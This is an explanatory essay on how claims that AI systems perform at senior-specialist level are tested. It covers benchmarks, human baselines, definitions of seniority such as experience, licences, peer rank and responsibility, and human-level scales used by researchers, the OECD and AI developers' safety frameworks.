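# How Claims That AI Works at Senior-Specialist Level Are Assessed

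## What a claim of senior-specialist level says

People who build, test, buy and regulate AI systems often describe them by human rank, such as "PhD-level", "research intern", "mid-career engineer" or "senior specialist". A level claim is a statement that an AI system performs as well as a named rank of human worker on some class of work. Testing such a claim is a measurement problem, and much of the vocabulary comes from psychology and education, where people argued over what a test score means long before language models existed.

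In July 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5 with a *System Card* (2026), a document of test results and risk judgements. The *System Card* reports that Opus 5 exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the automated AI research tasks in an internal suite. But in the same document Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

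The suite is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. One task is to make a small, heavily used piece of code run faster. Opus 5 achieved a speedup of about 449 times, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human effort. Another task involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. The model passed 80.9 percent of the complex tests, short of the 90 percent that Anthropic also equates with 40 hours. A computer can calculate these results, and Anthropic compares them with an amount of human effort without specifying how senior the person is. The judgement about substitution does refer to a rank, but it isn't based on a score. It rests mainly on what Anthropic's staff saw when they used the model in their daily work before release.

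Anthropic used the suite to rule abilities out. If a model failed, the company could be confident that it lacked what speeding up research probably requires. Passing never supported the opposite conclusion, because a system may do every exercise well and still lack something that the exercises leave out. By July the suite was close to saturation, the point at which systems score too high for a test to tell them apart, and Anthropic had stopped relying on it for its decision. This difficulty is general. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure.

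In its June system card for the model Mythos 5, Anthropic gave a further reason to expect such a split: AI capabilities in real settings tend to lag behind performance on well-specified, measurable tasks. The Opus 5 card has an example from biology. In a test by the company Dyno Therapeutics, participants receive RNA sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that should score high. Dyno gave the test to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Their results are a human baseline, the measured performance of a sample of people on the same tasks as the AI system. Opus 5 averaged above the 75th percentile of the group.

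Anthropic also gave an early version of the model a longer assignment. It had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign by itself and deliver 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. One run ended with 17 unranked designs, after the model had given up on avoiding the related protein. The other delivered nothing, and the model produced no output for the final eight hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs on the same assignment, so at least one system that summer could do the work. Two runs are limited evidence, but Opus 5's good result over two hours did not predict well how it would perform over a day.

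### The six parts of a level claim

Nobody can check a claim that AI works at "senior-specialist level on complex intellectual tasks" until whoever makes it specifies the system and its scaffold, the class of tasks, the reference group, the working conditions, the measure and the threshold.

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system being tested. A model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, and developers produce several versions of a model before they release one. Anthropic ran its research suite on an earlier version of Opus 5, which it judged representative of the final one. The two protein runs used different effort settings, and with only one run at each setting, nobody can tell whether the setting or chance caused the difference in results. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a system's best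 performance through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes expertise in both science and language models and, often, several rounds of trying. Careless testing therefore understates what a system can do, and a busy customer may get less from the system than painstaking testers did.

The class of tasks also matters. In July 2026, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* covered a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which popular AI models scored below 25 percent on professional tasks and averaged 2.6 percent on the hardest ones. These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the two concern different models and different tasks, but "complex intellectual tasks" would describe either set of tasks. Choosing tasks also raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which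 a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of comparisons between AI and human experts, cites a large study that found weaknesses in nearly all the benchmarks it examined, either in how their makers defined the ability or in how well the tasks represented it.

The reference group is the set of people whose performance defines the level. To recruit a reference group of senior specialists, a researcher first needs to specify a field, a qualification and a number of years of experience. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) defined such a group at the junior level. Barton's employer, Mercor, which publishes an accounting benchmark, hired 12 licensed junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from it. On the four tasks compared, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its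 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The accountants averaged about 37 percent, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The study is small and the company has an interest in the subject, but Barton appropriately limits the conclusion to medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks, on which frontier models are faster and more accurate than junior accountants. The study does not show how the models compare with accountants who have twenty years of practice. The accountants' scores also ranged from zero to about 90 percent, so "accountant level" alone would be ambiguous, but Barton specifies that the models beat even the best of the twelve.

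Working conditions include the time, tools, information and help available to both the people and the machine. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed between 80 and 85.5 percent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists, the cases were extreme, and the researchers had barred the physicians from using search engines or consulting colleagues. Few doctors would work without such help on a case that baffled them. Some of the gap must come from the ban, but readers cannot tell from the study how much.

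The measure is what the assessor counts, such as correct answers, experts' preferences between two pieces of work, hours or money. An average can hide poor reliability, which for an AI system means how consistently it succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task. (A test is also called reliable when a repeat or a second grader gives the same result.) One popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The rate is often 50 percent, though a firm would not keep a senior accountant who got half the accounts wrong. Margondai and colleagues report that the horizon at 80 percent is about a quarter as long.

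The last part of the claim is the threshold, the result that counts as reaching the level. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers evaluated AI output on a wide range of tasks from the American labour market. On text-based tasks, language models produced work that a manager would call minimally sufficient 60 percent of the time, and superior work 26 percent of the time. The models and tasks are the same in both figures, so the difference comes only from the threshold. Anyone who calls this "professional level" has to decide which of the two thresholds a professional is expected to meet.

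With all six blanks filled, the vague claim might look like this for accounting. The details are invented.

| Part | Vague claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| System and scaffold | Unstated | Claude Opus 5 as released, at its highest effort setting, with spreadsheet software, file search and the tax code, and no human help after the first instruction |
| Class of tasks | "Complex intellectual tasks" | Year-end accounts and tax advice for mid-sized companies: 200 client files, picked at random from last year's work at ten firms |
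| Reference group | "Senior specialist" | Licensed accountants with at least ten years of practice who handle such files now |
| Working conditions | Unstated | The same files and instructions for both sides, and up to two working days per file; the accountants keep their usual software and may ring a colleague |
| Measure | Unstated | Blind pairwise comparison, in which other senior accountants choose the better of two pieces of work without knowing who or what made each, plus a count of serious errors |
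| Threshold | "Level" | The system's work wins at least as many comparisons as it loses, with no more serious errors than the accountants make |

A firm with access to the files could run this test, and the system could fail it. If the system passed, the result would cover year-end accounts and tax advice for mid-sized companies. Anyone extending the claim to auditing, let alone law or engineering, would need to test those too.

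### Performing a task and holding a job

Even the accounting test would not show whether the system could replace one of the accountants. Replacement is the subject of the substitution test, which requires more than good work on assigned files, because part of a senior person's job is to notice things nobody assigned them to look for.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a company benchmark of 50 simulated tax cases with 1,789 files in total, includes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly worked out that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she could lose the tax break if the sale slipped past around the end of August 2027, because the rule requires two years of residence in the five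 years before the sale. A grader with an answer key to Anna's question would have given the agent full marks, even though the omission would have given a client some reason to complain.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, takes the objection further. It argues that complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs, and compares using them to searching under the streetlight. Its main example is GDPval, OpenAI's expensive and carefully built collection of realistic job tasks, so the criticism is not limited to poorly made benchmarks.

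Jobs also change when a machine takes over part of them. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives the example of bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who counted fewer notes and spent more time selling services and building relationships with clients. An observer who concluded from the machines' good performance that the job would soon vanish would have been wrong, and no test of the machines could have shown why.

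Task tests are still useful because they are quicker and cheaper than trying a system out in a job for a year, and other people can repeat them. They can also refute a claim, because a system that cannot do the tasks that fill a senior accountant's week cannot do the senior accountant's job. Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that a system can do the whole job.

In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which found that recent models could complete much longer tasks than before, including ones that take a human expert about a working week, but that no model yet met the standard on work that still calls for judgement. Similarly, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model at the time, a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results but, with some uncertainty, thought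 it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### What hangs on such claims

Buyers see claims about an AI's level in advertising. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model had scored higher than any other on a finance benchmark "for senior-level reasoning". Here "senior-level" describes the test, and the comparison is with other models. A bank that bought the model believing it had been compared with senior analysts would be relying on a claim Anthropic had not made.

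Employers have to guess which levels of work an AI system will cover. AI Magazine (2026) reported that the junior roles most exposed to AI were seven times as likely to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership, as those least exposed. The figure doesn't establish why, but employers probably ask beginners for these skills because they expect software to do some of the work beginners used to do.

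Developers also use human levels of ability in their safety rules. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research if it could fully replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. In July Anthropic judged that neither condition was met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met based on the models it expected to build, although in a system card dated the day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet it.

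Forecasters use levels of human performance as milestones for AI. According to gentic.news' *AI Now Surpasses Human Experts in Technical Domains, Study Finds*, one research team estimated that AI passed the level of a "domain expert" on technical benchmarks in 2025 and would reach that of a "top performer" by October 2027, with a 95 percent confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The team warned that data on human performance are sparse in many fields and inconsistently collected, so the date may be much more precise than the level it refers to.

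## What makes a human specialist senior

Employers, regulators and researchers define seniority differently. Some count years of experience, others look at degrees and licences or at standing among colleagues, and many employers go by the responsibility of the job. An accountant who heads a department after eight years may have more responsibility than one who has practised for twenty without running a team. Anyone who tests an AI system against senior specialists has to choose a definition first, and the choice matters because the system could meet some definitions quite easily and others perhaps never.

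### Years of experience

Years of experience are the easiest measure of seniority to check, and the hypothetical accounting test above required ten. An AI system has no career, so under this definition it must work as well as people who have practised for that long. How demanding this standard is depends on how much people improve with practice.

Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, summarises a well-known account of how adults acquire skill, which he developed with Hubert Dreyfus. A novice applies rules to features that anyone can recognise without knowing the context. An advanced beginner starts to notice what recurs in real cases, and a competent performer chooses a plan. A proficient performer sees at a glance what matters but still has to work out what to do, while an expert mostly knows what to do without working it out. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), who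 add a sixth stage called mastery, argue that in normal circumstances "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works".

These stages describe how a person reaches an answer, so they are hard to use as a threshold for AI. A language model that writes twenty pages of reasoning before it gives a diagnosis works like someone well below the expert stage, even if its diagnoses are better than an expert's.

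The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson thought that the kind of practice mattered more than time on the job. By deliberate practice he meant training designed to correct particular weaknesses, with full concentration and feedback, and few people spend their working day that way. In 1993 he and his colleagues claimed that such practice could "largely" account for differences in how well people eventually perform. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) reports that it accounted for only about a third of the variance in performance among chess players and musicians, after correcting for measurement error. Ericsson's reply to later critics, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, cites an analysis limited to studies that met stricter criteria, in which practice explained more than half. Much of the dispute is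 therefore about which hours to count. Near the top, hours may hardly separate people. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* cites a meta-analysis in which accumulated practice did not reliably distinguish between athletes at national level and above.

Medicine has the most evidence on how performance varies with ordinary years of work. *Systematic review* (2005) covers research from 1966 to 2004. Doctors' performance fell with years in practice on every outcome in 32 of its 62 evaluations and rose on every outcome in one. The results are different in *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), which covers the next sixteen years of research. Of its 63 evaluations, 43 percent showed an at least partly positive link with experience, 35 percent showed none and 22 percent showed a negative one. More experienced doctors were safer, particularly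 in surgery. Both reviews count evaluations, so a small study weighs as much as a large one, and neither total shows how much a year of practice changes performance.

Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, looked at age, which is related to experience but not the same. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, though differences in deaths from operations were inconsistent, and the limited data outside surgery favoured younger doctors. One reason for these mixed results is that several things change at once as doctors age. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists declining memory, growing distance from medical school, outdated knowledge, more patients seen and narrower specialisation, and concludes that researchers usually cannot separate them. A machine could share some of these changes, such as outdated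 knowledge, without the others.

For the accounting test, ten years of practice is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it appears, and the assessor would still need to find out whether the accountants were good.

### Degrees and licences

The European Qualifications Framework (EQF) is a scale for comparing qualifications across countries. Europass' *Description of the eight EQF levels* matches levels 6, 7 and 8 to the three main cycles of European higher education, roughly the bachelor's, master's and doctorate. "PhD-level" therefore has something like an official meaning, which includes more than people usually mean when they use the phrase for software.

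Each level covers knowledge, skills, and responsibility and autonomy. At level 4, a person has "factual and theoretical knowledge in broad contexts" and can "supervise the routine work of others" in usually predictable settings. At level 7, a person has "highly specialised" knowledge, some of it at the forefront of the field, and can "manage and transform" settings that are "complex, unpredictable and require new strategic approaches". Level 8 adds "substantial authority" and a sustained commitment to developing new ideas.

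A test of difficult science questions covers the knowledge column and some of the skills column. A system that answers them as well as people with doctorates has matched them on part of what Europass describes. To test the rest, an assessor would have to give the system something more like a doctorate, with an unsolved problem, a long time to work on it, and examiners who ask why it chose one method and dropped another.

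Licences are even weaker evidence of seniority, because a licence usually marks the minimum for practising. All twelve junior accountants in Barton's study had one. A system that passes a licensing exam has shown that it knows what a beginner must know, but the exam was not designed to test whether a candidate could do the work of someone twenty years into the profession.

### Rank among peers

Another way to find senior people is to ask their colleagues. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite the psychologist James Shanteau's definition of experts as the people their own profession recognises as its most capable practitioners. Job titles often serve as a proxy for this recognition. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* sorted 18 doctors into experts and competent non-experts by the posts they held.

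Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can judge how well their colleagues will perform, using six workshops with 123 experts in medicine, ecology and related fields. The participants introduced themselves, then privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions from their own field. People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with the ratings others gave them (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation), even where most of them had met only through introductions lasting about a minute. The ratings also rose with years of experience. But they did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any of the workshops, before or after the group discussed the questions.

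The groups had between 13 and 25 members, who each answered five to ten questions, so Burgman and colleagues could easily have missed a modest relationship between experts' standing and their accuracy. After discussion, the better-regarded experts tended to be closer to the truth in most groups. Still, the participants expected a strong relationship, and the study should have detected one.

An assessor can avoid the problem by ranking people on results, as chess federations do. This definition of seniority is the easiest for a machine to meet, because it only has to score higher than most of the people on the same test. In some professions even the top-ranked people are not good at the work, so a high rank there is not impressive.

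Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have a real opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with clear, rapid feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but interviewers drew out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Share prices offer no such cues, because prices would already reflect any public information that could predict them. People can feel equally sure in both situations, so their confidence does not show whether their intuition is reliable.

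Shanteau's review found real expertise among accountants, test pilots, astronomers and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Some professions were on both lists. Auditors may be good with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. So "the level of a senior auditor" could be a high or low standard, depending on the task.

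Mechanical rules have long matched or outperformed professionals at some tasks. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with such rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in only 8. They did better largely because they applied weak cues consistently, which does not make them equivalent to senior psychologists.

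*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses the two conditions to argue for automated graders built on expert judgement, and suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and financial risk may meet them. This seems to conflict with Shanteau's list. Both may be right if expertise is fractionated, but anyone using experts as the standard for a machine would first have to show that the experts are good at the particular task.

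### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

It is difficult to show that a specialist judges well when nobody knows the right answers, as with many of the judgements that firms pay senior people to make. *Empirical assessment of expertise* introduced a measure for such cases, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index. A good judge must respond differently to different cases (discrimination) and respond the same way when a case is repeated (consistency). The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency.

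Suppose two reviewers rate three company files from 0 to 100 for the risk of a serious accounting error. Each rates every file twice, some weeks apart and with the names changed. The numbers are invented.

| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |
| Reviewer B | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 200 | 200 | 1 |

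Reviewer A's averages for the three files are 20, 50 and 80, and the overall average is 50. The squared distances from the overall average are 900, 0 and 900, which total 1,800. Multiplying by two (the ratings per file) and dividing by two (the number of files minus one) gives a discrimination of 1,800. Each of the six ratings is 2 points from its file's average, so the squared distances total 24, and dividing by three (one repeat per file) gives an inconsistency of 8. The index is 1,800 divided by 8, or 225. Reviewer B's score of 1 means that B's ratings differ between files no more than would be expected from B's inconsistency alone.

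People do vary a great deal in consistency. Feldon, in *Expertise*, cites Shanteau's finding that weather forecasters who saw the same information twice gave almost identical forecasts, with a correlation of 0.98, while for stockbrokers it was 0.40. (Experts also disagree with one another, which is a separate problem for anyone who needs them as graders.)

A high index does not prove that a judge is right. A reviewer who rated the three files in reverse, at 80, 50 and 20, with the same small variation would also score 225. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer whose reasoning is consistent, and perhaps eloquent, but has no link to performance. The index can also miss expected differences. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography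 students to rate the risk in flying scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the groups' scores did not differ significantly and had no relationship with flight experience. Perhaps the scenarios were too easy to tell apart, but an assessor could make the same mistake when choosing cases to test an AI system.

The index is also harder to apply to software, which can easily be perfectly consistent. A program that rated each file by its number of pages would give different files different ratings and repeat them exactly. Its inconsistency would be zero, so its index would be infinite. For AI, the index is therefore better for ruling out senior-level judgment than for confirming it. If a model rates the same file 30 on Monday and 70 on Thursday, it is clear even without an answer key that the model isn't judging like a good senior reviewer.

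### Responsibility

Employers' job ladders give much more weight to what a person is responsible for. The Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA) is a widely used ladder for computing jobs, and its levels are also recommended by SFIA for other knowledge-intensive professions. SFIA's *Alternative layout of behavioural factors* lists seven levels: follow; assist; apply; enable; ensure and advise; initiate and influence; and set strategy, inspire and mobilise. Level 5 seems closest to a senior specialist, since a person at that level "provides authoritative guidance in their field". The table compares it with level 3.

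| | Level 3 in SFIA | Level 5 in SFIA | What level 5 would require of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision needed | "has work reviewed at agreed milestones" | "Works under broad direction", on work that is "self-initiated" | Find and start the necessary work without a prompt for each task |
| Ambiguity handled | Work "sometimes complex and non-routine", with standard methods | "fundamental principles in a range of unpredictable contexts" | Notice when no standard method fits, and find another way |
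| Scope | "Works with and influences team decisions" | "Influences critical decisions in their domain" | Divide up a large job, delegate parts of it and give advice that others act on |
| Accountability | "manages own work within deadlines" | "Accountable for delivering significant work outcomes" | Answer for the result, including the parts that others did |

Higher levels also require more knowledge, but a person could know everything required at level 5 and still hold a level 3 job. Researchers have since written level scales for AI systems, and they faced the same choice of whether to grade what a system can do or what people let it do.

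Suppose a tax system scores higher than 95 of 100 senior tax accountants on the same test. That ranks it as an unusually good senior specialist, but at the firm that uses it, it works at about SFIA level 2, where a person "receives instructions and guidance, has work regularly reviewed". A partner picks each client file, writes the instructions and checks the return before it goes out. When a client's question rests on a misunderstanding, the system answers the question as asked, much as the agent in Surge AI's benchmark did with Anna's condo. When two deadlines clash, it waits for someone to tell it which comes first. If a return turns out to be wrong, the partner apologises and the firm pays.

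The system's makers could reply that the comparison is unfair, because responsibility is partly a legal and social status that no test of ability could confer. A firm authorises someone to sign, a court can hold that person liable, and colleagues accept the person's decisions. An accountant's authority can change while their skill stays the same, as when they are promoted or move to a country that doesn't recognise their licence. If a system is at level 2 because of the firm's rules, its level reflects those rules rather than its ability.

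This is right about signatures and liability, but it doesn't excuse everything in the example. The system was free to point out the client's misunderstanding or suggest which deadline mattered more. An assessor can test for such things by giving the system a vague brief and a problem the brief doesn't mention. An assessor can also partly test whether the system needs supervision, by having reviewers count the serious errors in its returns and in those of senior accountants. If the system's returns have many more, it needs the supervision, but if they have no more, the checking probably reflects the firm's caution.

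Accountability may affect ability too. Kahneman and Klein observe that the experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because it put them at direct personal risk. An AI system faces no such risk, but an assessor can measure how often it is wrong when it expresses confidence and compare that with the rate for people who could lose their licence. Employers and courts assign authority and liability, which are part of a senior specialist's job. A claim that a system could take over that job therefore has to address them, though a claim only about the quality of its work can reasonably leave them out.

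## Scales that place AI systems at human levels

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale rates performance from 0 to 5, and a separate scale rates how much autonomy people give a system, from work without any AI to an agent that acts alone. A system gets its performance rating by showing that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The hypothetical tax system that beat 95 of 100 senior accountants would therefore keep its rating even if a partner checked every return.

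Morris and colleagues proposed levels because people were using the term AGI for very different stages of AI. Two researchers had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, a use of the term that corresponds to the scale's lowest AI level, Emerging. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place three levels higher. A scale can include both definitions, and it lets policymakers prepare for the risks of each stage instead of arguing about a single threshold. Morris and colleagues expect job displacement at around the Expert level and think the most extreme risks are most likely at Exceptional and above. They modeled their scale on the levels of driving automation, which have made it easier to discuss policy on self-driving cars.

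### Percentiles of skilled adults

The scale uses percentiles for levels 2 to 4. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 percent of the people in the reference group. The examples come from the original paper.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
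| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None in 2023 |

A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, even if it does better on some. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging overall, because it was weaker at most other tasks.

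They call these placements approximate and propose no test that would settle them. They leave open which tasks a general system must do and what share of them it must pass, although they expect that share to be very high. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines ways of judging claims about AGI, makes a similar criticism and points out that the choice of tests and any later revision remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the scale.

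Another objection, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out five levels of generality. At level 3, an agent works across domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. At level 5, it can do every cognitive task that people can. A claim about "complex intellectual tasks" needs something like the middle levels, because it covers more than one trade but much less than all of human thought.

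The word "skilled" is more of a problem for assessing claims about senior specialists, because it can cover people outside the profession. For English writing, Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system rated Expert therefore has to write better than nine in ten of those adults, a standard that many junior journalists would probably meet. They also rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, though professional illustrators might have been a more suitable comparison.

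The tax system's level would also depend on the comparison group. It is at the 95th percentile of senior tax accountants, which makes it Expert, but it would probably be above the 99th percentile of everyone who can fill in a tax return, which would make it Exceptional.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Morris co-wrote, proposes a different reference group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. People and systems would do the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, in ten areas such as reasoning, memory, attention and social cognition. Each system would get a percentile in each area instead of a single overall level, so a weakness in one area would stay visible. The profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems. Good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, social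 cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

Changing the comparison group can change a result completely. Suppose 1,000 adults take a difficult tax test, and the ten tax accountants among them all score higher than everyone else. A system that beats the other 990 but none of the accountants is at the 99th percentile of adults but last among the accountants. A broad sample suits Burnell and colleagues because they want to know whether a system has the mental abilities that people in general have. A developer who advertised a 99th-percentile result from such a sample as "expert level" would be misusing it.

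### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out a fixed standard. They complain that people change what they would count as AGI each time AI masters a task that seemed to need human intellect. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide it into ten areas, taken from a theory of mental abilities that has shaped most major intelligence tests. Each area is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

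OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 3 points for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

Because every area has the same weight, reacting quickly counts for as much as mathematics. Ability beyond that of a well-educated adult earns no extra points. The mathematics area covers arithmetic through calculus, so a system that can prove new theorems gets the same 10 points as one that is only sound on calculus. A system could therefore do accounts better than any accountant and still score well below 100, or score 100 while knowing no more tax law than an educated layperson.

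Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure core mental abilities rather than specialised know-how, and they don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. For a claim about senior work, the zero for memory is probably more informative than the total. An accountant who remembered nothing of last year's audit would struggle to advise the client this year without very good notes, and a scaffold may or may not provide such notes for a model.

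Burnell and colleagues cite this scale among recent efforts that they believe do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Assigning a percentile requires actual adults to take the test, not just an imagined "well-educated adult."

### Abilities described in words

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries, uses written descriptions instead. Its AI Capability Indicators compare AI and robots with human skills on nine five-level scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and social interaction. The OECD published the indicators in beta because it expected to need more discussion with AI researchers and psychologists.

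A small group of specialists wrote each scale, looked at existing tests and judged where current systems belonged. The language group sampled half of the roughly 40 kinds of task that researchers use and put the most advanced language models at about level 3. ChatGPT 4o was at level 2 for social interaction, with strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO was also at level 2, although its strengths are nearly the opposite, since it has a body but is worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems.

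On problem solving, language models were rated at level 3 for taking in problems written in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle. These ratings date from the time of ChatGPT 4o, and models have improved greatly since.

Levels on the OECD's scale rise mainly with how messy a problem is, and much less with how hard it is. Levels 1 and 2 cover problems stated in the precise terms of a field, as open questions in mathematics usually are. Even a proof that mathematicians had sought for a century would therefore not raise a model very far on the scale. At level 4, a system must make sense of a complicated social situation, identify what needs solving and find an approach.

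This ordering suits the question of seniority quite well, though it may seem perverse to a mathematician. Under it, a system gets credit for noticing what nobody mentioned, such as the deadline in the case of Anna's condo.

Specialists still need a lot of judgment to apply written levels. The creativity scale puts surprising output at level 3. The OECD finds this quality in recent models, but in the same chapter it describes most generative systems as struggling to produce surprising outputs. No comprehensive test of creativity exists, so the level depends on which examples the specialists have in mind. A different group could use the same descriptions and give the same model another level.

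### Years of practice as a label for tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. The levels run from apprentice to expert, who has about ten years' experience. The labels are useful for explaining results to government officials, who may not be able to judge a piece of code but can picture someone with ten years in the job.

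But the number of years describes the task, and somebody has to estimate it. The estimate could come from specialists' opinions, but it would be more convincing if people with two, five and ten years of practice had all tried the task and only the last group had usually succeeded. Even then, the mixed evidence from medicine suggests that ten years of practice is an unreliable measure of skill. Researchers can also compare people and models statistically, by fitting their scores to a single scale.

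People and models may also need different things to solve the same task. A person might need ten years to come across enough obscure software to recognise a particular flaw, while a model may have been trained on descriptions of that software. If the model finds the flaw, it has shown that it can do the task, but not that it has learned the other things a person learns in ten years, such as when to wake the head of security at night.

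### The mid-career research engineer

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches obligations to a human level of capability. The company uses thresholds to identify when a model is capable enough to pose a risk of severe harm, so that it can have protections ready in time. One of the three areas it tracks is AI self-improvement, a system's ability to speed up AI research.

A model reaches the High threshold in this area if its impact, relative to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, equals giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months. OpenAI must then halt further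 development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations under the framework, senior management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The first models OpenAI assessed under this version, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in any area. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

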